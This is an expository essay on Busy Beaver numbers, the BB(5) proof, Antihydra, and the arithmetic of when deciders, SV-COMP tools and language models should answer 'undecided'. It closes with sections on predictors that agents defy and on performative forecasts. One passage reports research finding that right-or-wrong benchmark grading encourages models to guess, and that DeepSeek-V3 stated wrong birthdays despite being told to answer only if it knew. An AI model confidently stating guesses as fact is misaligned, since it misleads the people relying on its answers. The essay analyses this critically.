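The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Radó thought in 1963 that the case of four states was "entirely hopeless", but Allen Brady published a proof of the value for four states twenty years later. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and Brady predicted the following year that nobody would ever prove this was the maximum. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof that it is. The proof came out of the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration that Tristan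 Stérin started in 2022. Most of its contributors have no academic affiliation, and some are anonymous.

### Proving that a machine never halts

Running five-state machines is cheap. The hard part was to prove that the others run forever. Nearly all the methods look for a closed set, which is a set of configurations with three properties:

- It contains the starting configuration.
- One step from any configuration in the set leads to another configuration in the set.
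- No configuration in the set halts.

A machine that starts inside such a set can never leave it, so it never halts. The set may include configurations the machine never reaches, which is useful because a large set with a simple description can be easier to check than the exact list of configurations the machine visits.

Here is a small machine that starts in state A:

| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
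|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move left, go to B | keep 1, move right, stay in A |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | keep 1, move left, stay in B |
| C | halt | keep 1, move right, go to A |

The machine sweeps back and forth over a block of 1s and adds a 1 at each end. It never repeats a configuration, because the block keeps growing, so a check for exact repetition would not settle it. A closed set does. Take all configurations in which the 1s form a single unbroken block and one of these descriptions applies:

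- The state is A, and the head is on the block or on the first 0 to its right. This includes the blank tape, where the block is empty.
- The state is B, the block isn't empty, and the head is on the block or on the first 0 to its left.
- The state is C, and the head is on the block.

Each line of the table leads from one of these configurations to another. In state B, for example, the head moves left through the block until it reaches a 0. It then writes a 1, switches to state C and moves right, back onto the block. The machine can halt only if it reads a 0 in state C, but in these configurations the head is always on a 1 in state C, so the machine runs forever.

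A decider must find such sets automatically. One of the most successful methods keeps only the state, the symbol under the head and a few symbols on either side. When the head moves, a symbol from outside this window enters it. The decider hasn't stored that symbol, so it tries every continuation it has already recorded on that side. There are only finitely many windows, so the process ends. If none of the windows it collects leads to halting, they describe a closed set. One symbol on each side is enough for the machine above. Whenever the state is B, the symbol to the right of the head is a 1, because the machine has just written it or passed over it. The step from B to C therefore always lands on a 1.

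Working backwards from the halting step can be even quicker. In *Turing machines deciders, part I*, Blanchard, Deka and colleagues (2025) discuss a five-state machine whose first 10,000 steps look chaotic. It halts only if it reads a 0 in state C. It can enter C only by moving left from B, and it can enter B only by writing a 1 in state A and moving right. It therefore always reads that 1 in state C, so the machine never halts.

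### The proof for five states

A five-state table has ten lines with 21 options each, including leaving the line empty, which makes the machine halt if it reaches that line. This gives about 16.7 trillion tables. The proof avoids checking most of them by starting with an empty table and filling in a line only when the machine reaches it. Each useful way to fill the line gives a new machine to run. If a machine runs forever without reaching an empty line, showing that it never halts also covers every way to fill its empty lines. The proof also treats machines as the same if they differ only in the names of their states or are mirror images of each other. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

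Each machine then goes through a series of deciders, which return HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. A machine that gets UNKNOWN moves on to the next method. Blanchard and colleagues give these totals, in a simplified order:

| Method | Machines that halt | Machines that run forever |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with a search for loops | 48,379,711 | 126,994,099 |
| Windows around the head | 0 | 6,005,142 |
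| Repeated words | 0 | 6,577 |
| Finite automata | 0 | 23 |
| Weighted finite automata | 0 | 17 |
| Simulation for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 | 0 |
| Individual proofs | 0 | 13 |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 0 | 24 |
| **Total** | **48,379,894** | **133,005,895** |

The loop search settles nearly 97% of the machines. In about 86% of the loops it finds, the machine repeats the same pattern while shifting along the tape. After the window method, only 6,837 machines remain unsettled.

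The method of repeated words replaces a long run of copies of a word, such as 01010101, with "three or more copies of 01". It then follows the machine on these abbreviated tapes. If this produces only finitely many abbreviated tapes and the machine halts on none of them, it runs forever.

A finite automaton is a simple program that reads a text from start to end with a fixed amount of memory. Here it must accept every configuration from which the machine would eventually halt, so if it rejects the starting configuration, the machine never halts. The weighted version also keeps a running total, so it can check, for example, that two blocks have the same length. Some of these automata took weeks of computing to find, but they are easy to check, so the proof stores all 40 instead of searching for them again.

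Individual proofs were necessary for 13 machines. Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, had identified all of them in 2003, when his own program left them unsettled. Five of them keep three numbers on the tape in a fixed relation, and another five run two binary counters that would make the machine halt if one overflowed at the wrong moment. The last three are unlike any of the others:

- Skelet #1 repeats a shifting pattern, but only after about 5.4 × 10^51 steps, and each repetition takes more than 8 billion.
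- Skelet #10 runs two counters that represent numbers as sums of Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the previous two). It would halt if they ever got out of step.
- Skelet #17 transforms a list of numbers according to complicated rules and would halt on one particular pattern of zeros and even numbers. It was the last of the five-state machines to fall.

An anonymous contributor called mxdys completed the proof in 2024 in Coq (now called Rocq), a program that checks formal proofs. Coq runs the enumeration and the deciders itself, so nobody has to trust that a contributor's program covered every machine. Missed machines were a concern with earlier work such as Brady's proof for four states, which relied partly on his own inspection of "voluminous printouts". The new proof confirms his result.

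For five-state machines on a blank tape, these methods together form a total and sound decider that never answers "undecided". The diagonal construction still produces a machine that they can't settle, but the proof shows that this machine has more than five states.

### Six states and Antihydra

The same enumeration for six states produces about 33 billion machines. A holdout is a machine that every decider tried so far has left undecided. According to bbchallenge's wiki page *BB(6)*, 1,303 holdouts remained on 30 October 2026, or about one machine in 25 million. The number is 608 if we count machines with equivalent halting problems as one. Contributors have simulated every holdout for at least 10^13 steps.

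The list of holdouts has shrunk quickly, from 1,458,704 in May 2023 to 4,408 in November 2024 and 1,214 in February 2026, according to bbchallenge. AI systems have contributed much more to the recent work than they did to the five-state proof. In October 2026, contributors used GPT-6 and a system called Aristotle to produce 22 proofs for machines with two states and five symbols. Rocq confirmed them the following month, leaving 37 holdouts of that size.

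Some of the six-state holdouts will probably resist much longer. The best known is Antihydra, which contributors isolated in June 2024. Blanchard and colleagues give rules that reduce its behaviour to a number and a counter. The number starts at 8 and the counter at 0, and each round has two steps:

1. If the number is even, add 2 to the counter. If it is odd, subtract 1, or halt if the counter is already 0.
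2. Multiply the number by 3/2 and round down.

The number goes through 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and 202, while the counter goes through 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9, 11, 10 and 12. Antihydra halts if and only if, at some point, the number sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

The machine looks extremely unlikely to halt. Suppose the numbers were even or odd at random, like coin tosses. The counter would then rise by 1/2 per round on average. Let q be the chance that it ever drops one below its current value. Half the time it drops at once, and half the time it rises by 2 and then has to drop three times, so q = 1/2 + q³/2. The relevant solution is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. To halt from a counter value of c, the machine needs c + 1 such drops, so the probability of halting is q^(c + 1). Blanchard and colleagues use an exponent of 1,073,720,885, since the counter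 is above one billion, and get a probability of about 10^(−224,394,395).

But Antihydra's rules fix every number in the sequence, so nothing in it is random, and nobody knows how to prove that odd numbers never become too frequent. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. That conjecture has remained unproved for decades. A closed set for Antihydra would have to guarantee that the counter never runs out, so we would need to know something about which numbers are even or odd arbitrarily far along the sequence.

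Probability arguments can also mislead. Blanchard and colleagues note that a bad model can predict with certainty that a machine halts when it provably doesn't. For one six-state machine, the estimated chance of running forever is 3/5, which leaves the question open.

### Three reasons for "undecided"

A decider may answer "undecided" because it had too little time. In the five-state proof, the loop search first ran with a limit of 130 steps, and a later run with a limit of 4,100 settled another 55,545 machines. If an undecided machine does halt, a decider could in principle settle it by running it for long enough.

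In practice, that may be more time than anyone could ever have. The current six-state record holder halts, but only after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. This number equals a tower of powers 2^2^2^… in which the number of twos is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. Contributors know that the machine halts because they proved rules that let them skip over enormous stretches of its run.

A decider may also answer "undecided" because it lacks a method that works on the program. If Antihydra runs forever, more simulation will never settle it, but a new idea in number theory might. Skelet #17 was in this position from 2003 until people worked out what it was doing. Whether a method is known depends on the mathematics of the time, so it can change without any change in the machine.

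The remaining possibility is that no proof exists in the theory the decider relies on. Most of mathematics fits into Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF. Blanchard and colleagues report a 748-state machine that searches through the proofs of ZF and halts if it finds a contradiction. Contributors have since proposed versions with 636 and 432 states, which still await verification. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZF can't prove that it does. A sound decider that answers "runs forever" only when it finds a proof in ZF will therefore never settle this machine.

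For the same reason, ZF can't prove the value of S(748) if ZF is consistent. If it could prove that value, it could also prove that the machine is still running after S(748) steps and therefore never halts. A stronger theory, such as ZF with the extra axiom "ZF is consistent", can prove that the machine never halts.

Nobody knows how small such a machine can be. Aaronson conjectures that ZF can't prove the value of S(20), and that Peano arithmetic can't prove the value of S(10). Both conjectures are compatible with Antihydra having an ordinary proof that nobody has found yet. If ZF is consistent and can't settle Antihydra, then Antihydra must run forever, because ZF can verify any finite run that ends in a halt. A long, failed search for a proof would not show that none exists.

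## When answering "undecided" is the better choice

A sound decider must answer "undecided" whenever it lacks a proof, even about a machine like Antihydra that almost certainly runs forever. A decider that may take a small risk of error could answer "runs forever" in such cases. Whether that is better than "undecided" depends on how useful a right answer would be and how harmful a wrong one would be.

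### The threshold for answering

Suppose a right answer earns r points, a wrong one costs c points and "undecided" earns nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns pr − (1 − p)c points on average. This is more than zero exactly when

p > c/(r + c)

The decider should answer when its probability of being right is above a threshold, and return "undecided" when it is below. The threshold is 50% if a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, and 90% if it does nine times as much harm.

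Here, p is the share of programs the decider gets right among those about which it is equally confident. It has to be defined over many programs because whether a particular program halts isn't a matter of chance. A decider is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches p. One that reports 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time will give a definite answer in many cases where "undecided" would be better.

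### A competition that penalises mistakes

SV-COMP is an annual competition for tools that check other programs. In its termination category, a tool receives a program written in C and must determine whether it stops on every possible input. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, give the scoring rules, from which the thresholds follow:

| Verdict | If right | If wrong | Threshold |
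|---|---|---|---|
| "Terminates" | +2 | −32 | 32/34, or 94.1% |
| "Does not terminate" | +1 | −16 | 16/17, or 94.1% |

The thresholds are equal because each penalty is 16 times the matching reward. If a tool has no information about a program except that 63% of the programs in its category terminate, it should therefore abstain. Guessing "terminates" every time would lose more than 10 points per program on average.

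A correct "does not terminate" earns its point only if the tool also supplies a witness, a description of an infinite run that a separate program can confirm. This raises the threshold for tools that are bad at producing witnesses. If a tool's witness passes the check with probability w when its verdict is right, the threshold is 16/(16 + w), or 97.6% for w = 0.4. A correct "terminates" earns its point without a confirmed witness, because few programs can yet check witnesses for termination.

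Each tool gets 15 minutes of processor time per program. Running out of time scores zero, just like "undecided", so a decider that sometimes never answers is treated as one that always answers "halts", "doesn't halt" or "undecided".

### Proving termination with a falling quantity

To prove that a loop ends, a tool can look for a quantity that falls with every pass and can't fall forever. Computer scientists call this quantity a ranking function. Consider this loop, where a and b start as positive whole numbers:

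```
while a > 0 and b > 0:
    if a > b then a = a - b
    else b = b - a
```

Each pass subtracts one positive whole number from another that is at least as large. The sum a + b therefore falls by at least 1 each time and never becomes negative, although neither number falls on every pass. So the loop ends after at most a + b passes, where a and b are the starting values. From 12 and 18, the sum goes from 30 to 18, 12 and then 6, where the loop stops.

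A tool can search for such a proof by trying simple formulas, such as weighted sums of the variables. For each formula, it uses a logic solver to check whether the value is at least 0 whenever the loop condition holds, and whether every pass lowers it by at least 1. If the solver confirms both, the proof covers all inputs, and the tool doesn't need to run the program.

Some loops need more than one number:

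```
while x > 0:
    if y > 0 then y = y - 1
    else x = x - 1 and read a new y from the user
```

The user can enter any whole number for y, so the starting values don't limit the number of passes. But x never rises, and y counts down between drops in x. The pair (x, y) therefore falls in dictionary order, which compares x first and y only when the x values are equal. Pairs of non-negative whole numbers can't fall forever in this order, so the loop ends.

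If a deterministic loop ends on every input, the number of passes remaining is a ranking function for it. The difficulty is finding a ranking function in a form that a solver can check. Nobody has found one for the Collatz procedure. A failed search doesn't show that a program runs forever, so a tool that finds no ranking function must return "undecided" unless it has separate evidence of an infinite run.

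### The 2026 results

The 2026 termination category had 2,146 programs and a maximum score of 3,734. Beyer and Strejček give these results for the three best tools, and the last column follows by subtraction:

| Tool | Score | Right, with points | Right, but witness unconfirmed | Wrong | No usable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 3,368 | 1,780 | 162 | 1 | 203 |
| UAutomizer | 2,616 | 1,558 | 5 | 0 | 583 |
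| AProVE | 2,077 | 1,011 | 42 | 0 | 1,093 |

The three tools gave 4,559 verdicts in total, one of which was wrong. A 94% threshold would allow far more risk on the programs with the least certain verdicts, but the tools may not be able to identify which programs are worth guessing about.

PROTON takes some risks when it answers "terminates". Its method for showing that a program runs forever is sound, but when that method finds nothing, PROTON falls back on what *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) calls "high-confidence termination checks". The rules permit this because "terminates" needs no confirmed proof. In 2026, PROTON never gave that verdict wrongly.

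A tool can also score lower than one that never answers. In the results published by SV-COMP (2026), Graves-CPA, an older tool without active support, scored −994. It earned 1,677 points across three of the category's four groups of programs and lost 115 in the fourth, which has only 34 programs. The groups carry equal weight regardless of size, so this loss outweighed the gains. The weighting doesn't change the threshold, because it multiplies the reward and the penalty for a program by the same factor.

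### Language models as termination deciders

Language models can also give verdicts on programs. They aren't sound, so their scores depend heavily on when they abstain. Sultan and colleagues tested five models on the 2,328 termination tasks from SV-COMP 2025, in which about two thirds of the programs terminate. All five received the same prompt and no training or tuning for the task. They could answer that a program terminates, that it doesn't, or "unknown", and had to supply a witness whenever they answered that it doesn't.

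Each model gave 20 answers per program, which were scored in two ways. The first method picked one answer at random. The second drew ten answers, ignored any that were "unknown", and accepted a verdict only if the rest all agreed. If they disagreed, the result was "unknown".

Requiring agreement raised every model's score. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 225 to 2,895 and GPT-4o's from −5,145 to 546. With this rule, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than every SV-COMP 2025 tool except PROTON.

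| Model | Score if ten must agree | "Unknown", single answer | "Unknown" if ten must agree | F1, single answer | F1 if ten must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,520 | 0.5% | 3% | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3,448 | 0.3% | 8% | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| CWM | 3,129 | 6% | 22% | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,895 | 2% | 23% | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 546 | 26% | 30% | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The rule works because it removes verdicts that a model gives inconsistently. If a model answers "terminates" 90% of the time for some program, ten independent answers all agree only about 35% of the time. If it is evenly split, all ten agree in about one set out of 500. But the rule can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time, because all ten answers will still agree.

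It isn't enough to abstain often, either. When giving single answers, GPT-4o answered "unknown" for 26% of programs, far more than any other model, yet its score was by far the lowest. A decider gains from abstaining only if it abstains on the programs it would otherwise get wrong.

The F1 columns combine the share of a model's "does not terminate" verdicts that are right with the share of nonterminating programs that it finds. F1 counts "unknown" as an error, so requiring agreement lowered the score for every model except GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 scores imply that only about 3% of its single answers were wrong, so most of its abstentions under the agreement rule must have replaced right answers. Abstaining still raised its SV-COMP score, because one mistake there cancels 16 right answers of the same kind.

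The models' witnesses were much less reliable than their verdicts. When GPT-5 correctly answered that a program doesn't terminate, its witness passed the check only 41% of the time, and Qwen3-32B's passed 25% of the time. Most rejected witnesses had the right format but didn't describe a possible infinite run. On 40 short programs, the models did better when they could give a formula for the inputs on which the program runs forever, instead of a witness in the competition's format. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 87% of these formulas right on the first attempt, compared with 80% of the witnesses for the same programs.

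The comparison with the SV-COMP tools is therefore more about verdicts than proofs. The models and tools also used different amounts of computing, and the models weren't official entrants. Performance fell as programs got longer, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in multithreaded programs. Newer models have superseded the ones in this study, so its scores are an outdated measure of what language models can do.

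### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers the way SV-COMP does. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this encourages models to state plausible falsehoods. When a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, the penalty c is zero, and so is the threshold. Any answer with some chance of being right therefore beats abstaining. For example, a guess at a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so it scores better on average than "I don't know".

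Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On such tests, a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty.

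"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding a confidence target t to the instructions of existing tests. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Putting r = 1 and c = t/(1 − t) into the threshold formula gives a threshold of t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 for 90%. SV-COMP's penalties correspond to a target of 94.1%. Stating the target matters because the right level of caution depends on the penalty.

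The point about scoring is simple arithmetic and hard to dispute. But a survey of benchmarks only indirectly supports the further claim that scoring is a main reason models keep making things up. Testing that claim would require training similar models under different grading rules and comparing how often they guess.

Kalai and colleagues argue that such errors are avoidable. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those cover and say "I don't know" to the rest, so it would never state a falsehood.

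### Questions that force a program to abstain or err

Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) reach a similar recommendation from computability theory in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*. They call reasoning consistent if it answers a problem correctly however the problem is worded, for example as "Tell me the time!" or "What is the time?". For some problems in basic arithmetic, a program can always be right if each problem comes in one fixed wording, but a program that accepts every wording and always answers will be wrong infinitely often.

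The difficulty comes from the many ways to describe a number. Bastounis and colleagues accept as a description any program that outputs fractions as close to the number as we ask. Their main example divides time between two medical treatments. In a simplified version that still shows the paradox, one treatment delivers a drug at a rate of 1/2 per second, the other delivers it at a rate of a, and the task is to say which is faster. If a is exactly 1/2, either answer is right.

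If each value of *a* has only one wording, then only one text describes the tie, *a* = 1/2. A program can store that text and give either answer when it appears. For every other text, it computes *a* with increasing precision until it can tell whether *a* is above or below 1/2.

If all wordings are allowed, infinitely many texts describe the tie, and no program can recognise them all. Suppose A is a program that always answers. We can describe a by a program that obtains its own text and, for each n, outputs a fraction within 1/2^n of a:

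```
approximate(n):
    run A for n steps on the question about this number
    if A has not answered then output 1/2
    if A answered "first" at step s then output 1/2 + 1/2^s
    if A answered "second" at step s then output 1/2 - 1/2^s
```

Before step s, every output is 1/2, which is close enough to the final value to count as a correct approximation. After A answers, the number turns out to be slightly above or below 1/2, whichever makes the answer wrong. This is the same construction as `contrary` in the consistent guessing problem, except that the tie replaces the program that never stops.

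A program can avoid the error by giving up. Bastounis and colleagues prove that, for their problems, a program can take a question and a time limit and either give a correct answer with a valid explanation or say "I don't know". In the simplified example, it would approximate a more and more closely until it could rule out 1/2 or ran out of time. With enough time, it answers every question except those about the tie. They conclude that an AI that reasons consistently and never answers wrongly must be able to say "I don't know".

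The theorem applies to programs that accept numbers described by arbitrary code, while numbers in everyday questions are written as plain digits. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), a paper on abstention in language models, cites the theorem but doesn't claim that current models reason consistently in the required sense, so it seems right not to apply the theorem to them directly.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no randomised checker can detect these errors with a probability above 1/2 on every input, and infer that such an AI can't be "almost sure" of its answers. A 94% threshold is still meaningful, because it requires only a success rate over the questions a decider actually receives, while their result rules out a guarantee for every possible question. SV-COMP can measure that rate on a fixed set of programs, but the measured rate is a poor guide to how the decider will perform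 if someone who knows its code chooses the questions.

### The cost of abstaining too often

Under SV-COMP's rules, a decider that always answers "undecided" would score 0. Less extreme caution also leaves more work for anyone who needs to know about every program. On 2,146 programs in 2026, AProVE made no mistakes but left 1,093 without a usable verdict, while PROTON made one mistake and left 203. Sultan and colleagues warn that requiring all ten answers to agree may produce too many "unknown" results, and suggest trying weaker forms of agreement.

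The threshold formula can include this cost. Suppose each "undecided" costs k points, perhaps because an engineer must then examine the program by hand. Answering is now better when pr − (1 − p)c is greater than −k, so the threshold becomes

p > (c − k)/(r + c)

With SV-COMP's values for "terminates" (r = 2 and c = 32), deducting 8 points for each abstention lowers the threshold from 94% to 71%. If an abstention loses as many points as a mistake, the threshold is zero and the decider should always give its best guess.

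## Predictions that an agent can learn and defy

The threshold formula assumes that giving an answer doesn't change which answer is right. This is true of the programs in SV-COMP, which run the same way whatever a tool reports about them. The assumption can fail for an agent that learns of a prediction before it acts.

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. An operator enters a prediction of which light will flash, and the box then flashes the other light. Doing so takes no intelligence or free will, since any machine that turns one of two inputs into one of two outputs can do it.

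A diagonal program contains one particular decider, but the box contains no predictor and reads whatever prediction it receives. The same box therefore defeats every predictor that has to reveal its prediction first, however much information the predictor has and however fast it calculates. But a bystander who sees the operator enter "red" can write "green" on paper, seal it in an envelope and be right every time.

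### Popper, MacKay and Scriven

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no physical machine could predict everything, even in classical physics, where the present state of the world fixes every later one. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, find three arguments in his paper. In two of them, a machine can't predict its own future because it can't fully describe its own act of describing or hold enough information about itself. In the third, which uses Gödel's theorem, a machine has to predict whether it will later be able to answer a question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better machine could print an error message whenever it met a mathematical question, which would be easy to predict. They find Popper's case unconvincing and add that he seems to have had doubts himself.

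Donald MacKay argued in 1960 that a prediction of your choice might no longer hold if you believed it. Suppose a scientist works out from the state of your brain that you will choose tea. If you believed this, your brain would no longer be in the state the scientist used, so the calculation might no longer apply. MacKay concluded that your choice is "logically indeterminate" until you make it, even if your brain is a deterministic machine. Rummens and Cuypers object that he counts a prediction as true only if it would stay true whether or not you believed it. In the ordinary sense of "true", a sealed note saying that you will choose tea is true if you do choose tea.

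Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, considered an agent that works out the prediction for itself, so that keeping it secret doesn't help. His proof has three conditions:

- The agent chooses rationally among at least two options and is able to take any of them.
- It values surprising the predictor more than the difference between its best and worst options. If the options are worth between 3 and 8 points to the agent, a surprise must be worth more than 5.
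- It knows what information the predictor has, and can draw the relevant conclusions from it before it has to choose.

Suppose the predictor's information is true and implies that the agent will choose option A. The agent has the same information and reaches the same conclusion, so it chooses something else. True information would then have implied something false, which is impossible. Scriven concludes that true information implies no prediction of the choice, and that this is worse for the predictor than having to keep a correct prediction secret.

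He distinguishes this strategy from choosing at random. If an agent picks one of n options at random, the predictor still guesses right with probability 1/n, but it is always wrong about an agent that duplicates the prediction and avoids it. If a surprise is worth u points, duplicating the prediction therefore earns u/n more on average. An agent with n options can falsify at most n − 1 different predictions, so it can't always make several predictors all wrong. For example, if two observers announce different colours for Ismael's box, one of them will be right.

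### Who finishes calculating first

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson found that Scriven's proof has a hidden assumption, that the predictor and the agent can both have enough computing time at once. They call this the Compatibility Premise. The predictor needs enough time to finish its prediction, because otherwise its failure shows only that it was too slow. The agent needs enough time to duplicate that prediction so that it can defy it.

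The premise may be false, because each side's calculation has to take account of the other's. Suppose the predictor needs an hour more than the agent has, and the agent needs an hour more than the predictor has. Either can win if it has at least an hour more than the other, but no pair of time limits is enough for both. If neither has a limit, neither ever finishes, as when two programs each simulate the other.

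Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there is some agent it can't predict, but they deny that this proves there is one agent that no predictor can predict. Likewise, every halting decider fails on some program, but no single program makes every decider fail.

Rummens and Cuypers restore the stronger conclusion by requiring the predictor to print its prediction, 0 or 1, at a fixed time. The agent reads the printout and acts later. It no longer has to duplicate any calculation, so the relative speed of the agent and predictor doesn't matter. Without the deadline, a fast enough predictor could wait until the agent had no time left to react, but they argue that this would hardly count as predicting. One simple agent now defeats every predictor, but only because every predictor must show the agent its prediction.

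### Determinism without a predictor

A universe is deterministic if its state at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every later time. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the laws and the position and motion of every particle, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Ismael's box is deterministic, so it seems this intelligence should be able to predict which light will flash, even if it has to enter its prediction into the box first.

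Rummens and Cuypers explain why a predictor inside the universe can't always be right by counting requirements. Let P be the number that the predictor prints and A the number that the agent then chooses. The laws and the initial state of the universe fix both. An observer outside the universe who makes a separate prediction P\* has only one further requirement to meet, that P\* equals A, and can always meet it by working out A. The predictor inside has no separate prediction to adjust. It is right only if P equals A, but both numbers are already fixed. Nothing guarantees that they are equal, and they never are if the agent always does the opposite of P.

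Suppose the predictor prints 0 whenever it fails to find a correct answer. The agent will then choose 1. Anyone can work this out in advance, including the predictor, but the predictor can't fix its answer by printing 1, because the agent would then choose 0.

This also answers Scriven's claim that the predictor's information implies no prediction. Complete information about a deterministic situation covers what the predictor will print or conclude, so it does imply what the agent will do. Scriven's proof shows that a predictor can't draw this conclusion when the agent will duplicate and defy it. He treats this as showing that the conclusion doesn't follow from the information, but an outsider whom the agent isn't tracking can still draw it.

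Ismael adds that nobody inside a universe like ours could have complete information anyway. Nothing travels faster than light, so if a light signal leaves a place one light-day away now, nobody here can know about it until it arrives tomorrow, and what happens here tomorrow may depend on it. Even if the laws are deterministic, no observer can know in advance about all the events that determine a later one.

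This explains why determinism doesn't guarantee a perfect predictor, but the box would defy the prediction even if the predictor had all the information. Ismael makes this point with a short program. The programmer knows every line of it but has to enter a prediction of its output as the input. The program then does the opposite, so the prediction is always wrong.

The paradox gives little support to free will in a deterministic world, though some philosophers have used it to defend that view. Rummens and Cuypers point out that a defiant machine is unpredictable in this sense without being free, and that someone who freely helps a neighbour mend a shed is still free if a friend predicted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* traces the worry about free will to the chain of physical causes leading to our actions, whether or not anyone can predict them. Syrakos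 (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, also rejects the inference from the paradox to free will.

### Forecasts that come true after publication

If an agent always does what someone has predicted, every announced prediction comes true. Elections and markets fall between this case and an agent that always defies predictions, because people partly follow a forecast or partly react against it. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern raised the problem of people reacting to economic forecasts. Herbert Simon gave an optimistic answer in 1954, as did Grunberg and Modigliani in *The Predictability of Social Events* the same year.

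*Performative Prediction* (2023) sets out their argument with a response function R. If a forecaster publishes x, the outcome is R(x). A published forecast is right if R(x) = x, and such an x is a fixed point of R. Suppose a candidate's vote share is

R(x) = 0.3 + 0.5x

when the published forecast is x. The candidate gets 30% even if the forecast is zero, and each extra point in the forecast adds half a point to the vote.

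| Published forecast | Vote share that results |
|---|---|
| 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 70% |

Solving x = 0.3 + 0.5x gives x = 0.6, so 60% is the only forecast that comes true. A pollster who didn't know the formula could find this forecast by publishing each result as the next forecast, if voters reacted the same way each time. Each result would be half as far from 60% as the forecast before it.

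Simon's graph shows why a fixed point exists for every continuous reaction. It plots the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1. The curve starts on or above the diagonal where the two are equal, because a vote share can't be less than 0, and ends on or below it, because the share can't be more than 1. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts of several quantities at once.

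Publishing a forecast can make it wrong, even if it would have been correct if kept secret. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models an event that becomes less predictable when a forecast is confident, for example because a candidate's supporters stay at home when victory looks certain. If the candidate would win with probability 90% without a published forecast, a secret forecast of 90% is correct. In this model, publishing 90% lowers the probability to about 64%, while publishing about 78% lowers it to that same value, so the published forecast is correct.

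Scriven notes that voters may know the pollster has adjusted the forecast and still have no reason to ignore it, since the adjustment already allows for how likely they are to ignore it. But he is right that the pollster must know the reaction curve, and that a voter who had the money to repeat the poll and could influence enough votes could spoil the forecast.

His more serious objection is that voters' reactions to a forecast can change abruptly. Suppose 55% of voters support a candidate, but ten of those 55 points come from people who will switch sides if the forecast shows the candidate winning. Any forecast above 50% then produces a vote of 45%, and any forecast of 50% or less produces 55%, so no published forecast is correct. If only three points came from such people, a forecast of 52% would be correct. An abrupt change at 50% is plausible because that is where the predicted winner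 changes.

*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some writers consider continuous reactions unrealistic and therefore think the 1954 result rarely applies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

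Ismael's box accepts only the predictions "red" and "green" and flashes the color that wasn't predicted, which is the most extreme kind of jump. If the operator could enter a probability x of red, and the box then flashed red with probability 1 − x, a forecast of 50% would be correct. Reflective oracles avoid contradiction in the same way. Scriven claims that an agent can defeat statistical predictions as easily as definite ones, by doing something (100 − r)% of the time when the prediction is r%. This fails when the prediction is 50%, because the agent then does exactly what was predicted. To defeat every percentage, the agent's reaction must jump. For example, it could always do the thing when the forecast is 50% or lower, and never when it is higher.

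### Why a forecaster may not publish the fixed point

A forecaster may earn more by publishing an inaccurate forecast even if an accurate one exists. A proper scoring rule is a payment scheme under which forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe, provided the report doesn't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that when reports do affect the outcome, the best-paid report is in general not a fixed point (a forecast that is still accurate after it is published).

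For example, suppose a bill passes with probability 0.3 + 0.5x after someone publishes the forecast x. The forecaster's loss is the squared difference between x and the result, which is 1 if the bill passes and 0 if it fails. The correct forecast, 60%, has an average loss of 0.24. A forecast of 100% is false, since the bill then passes only 80% of the time, but its average loss is 0.20 because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

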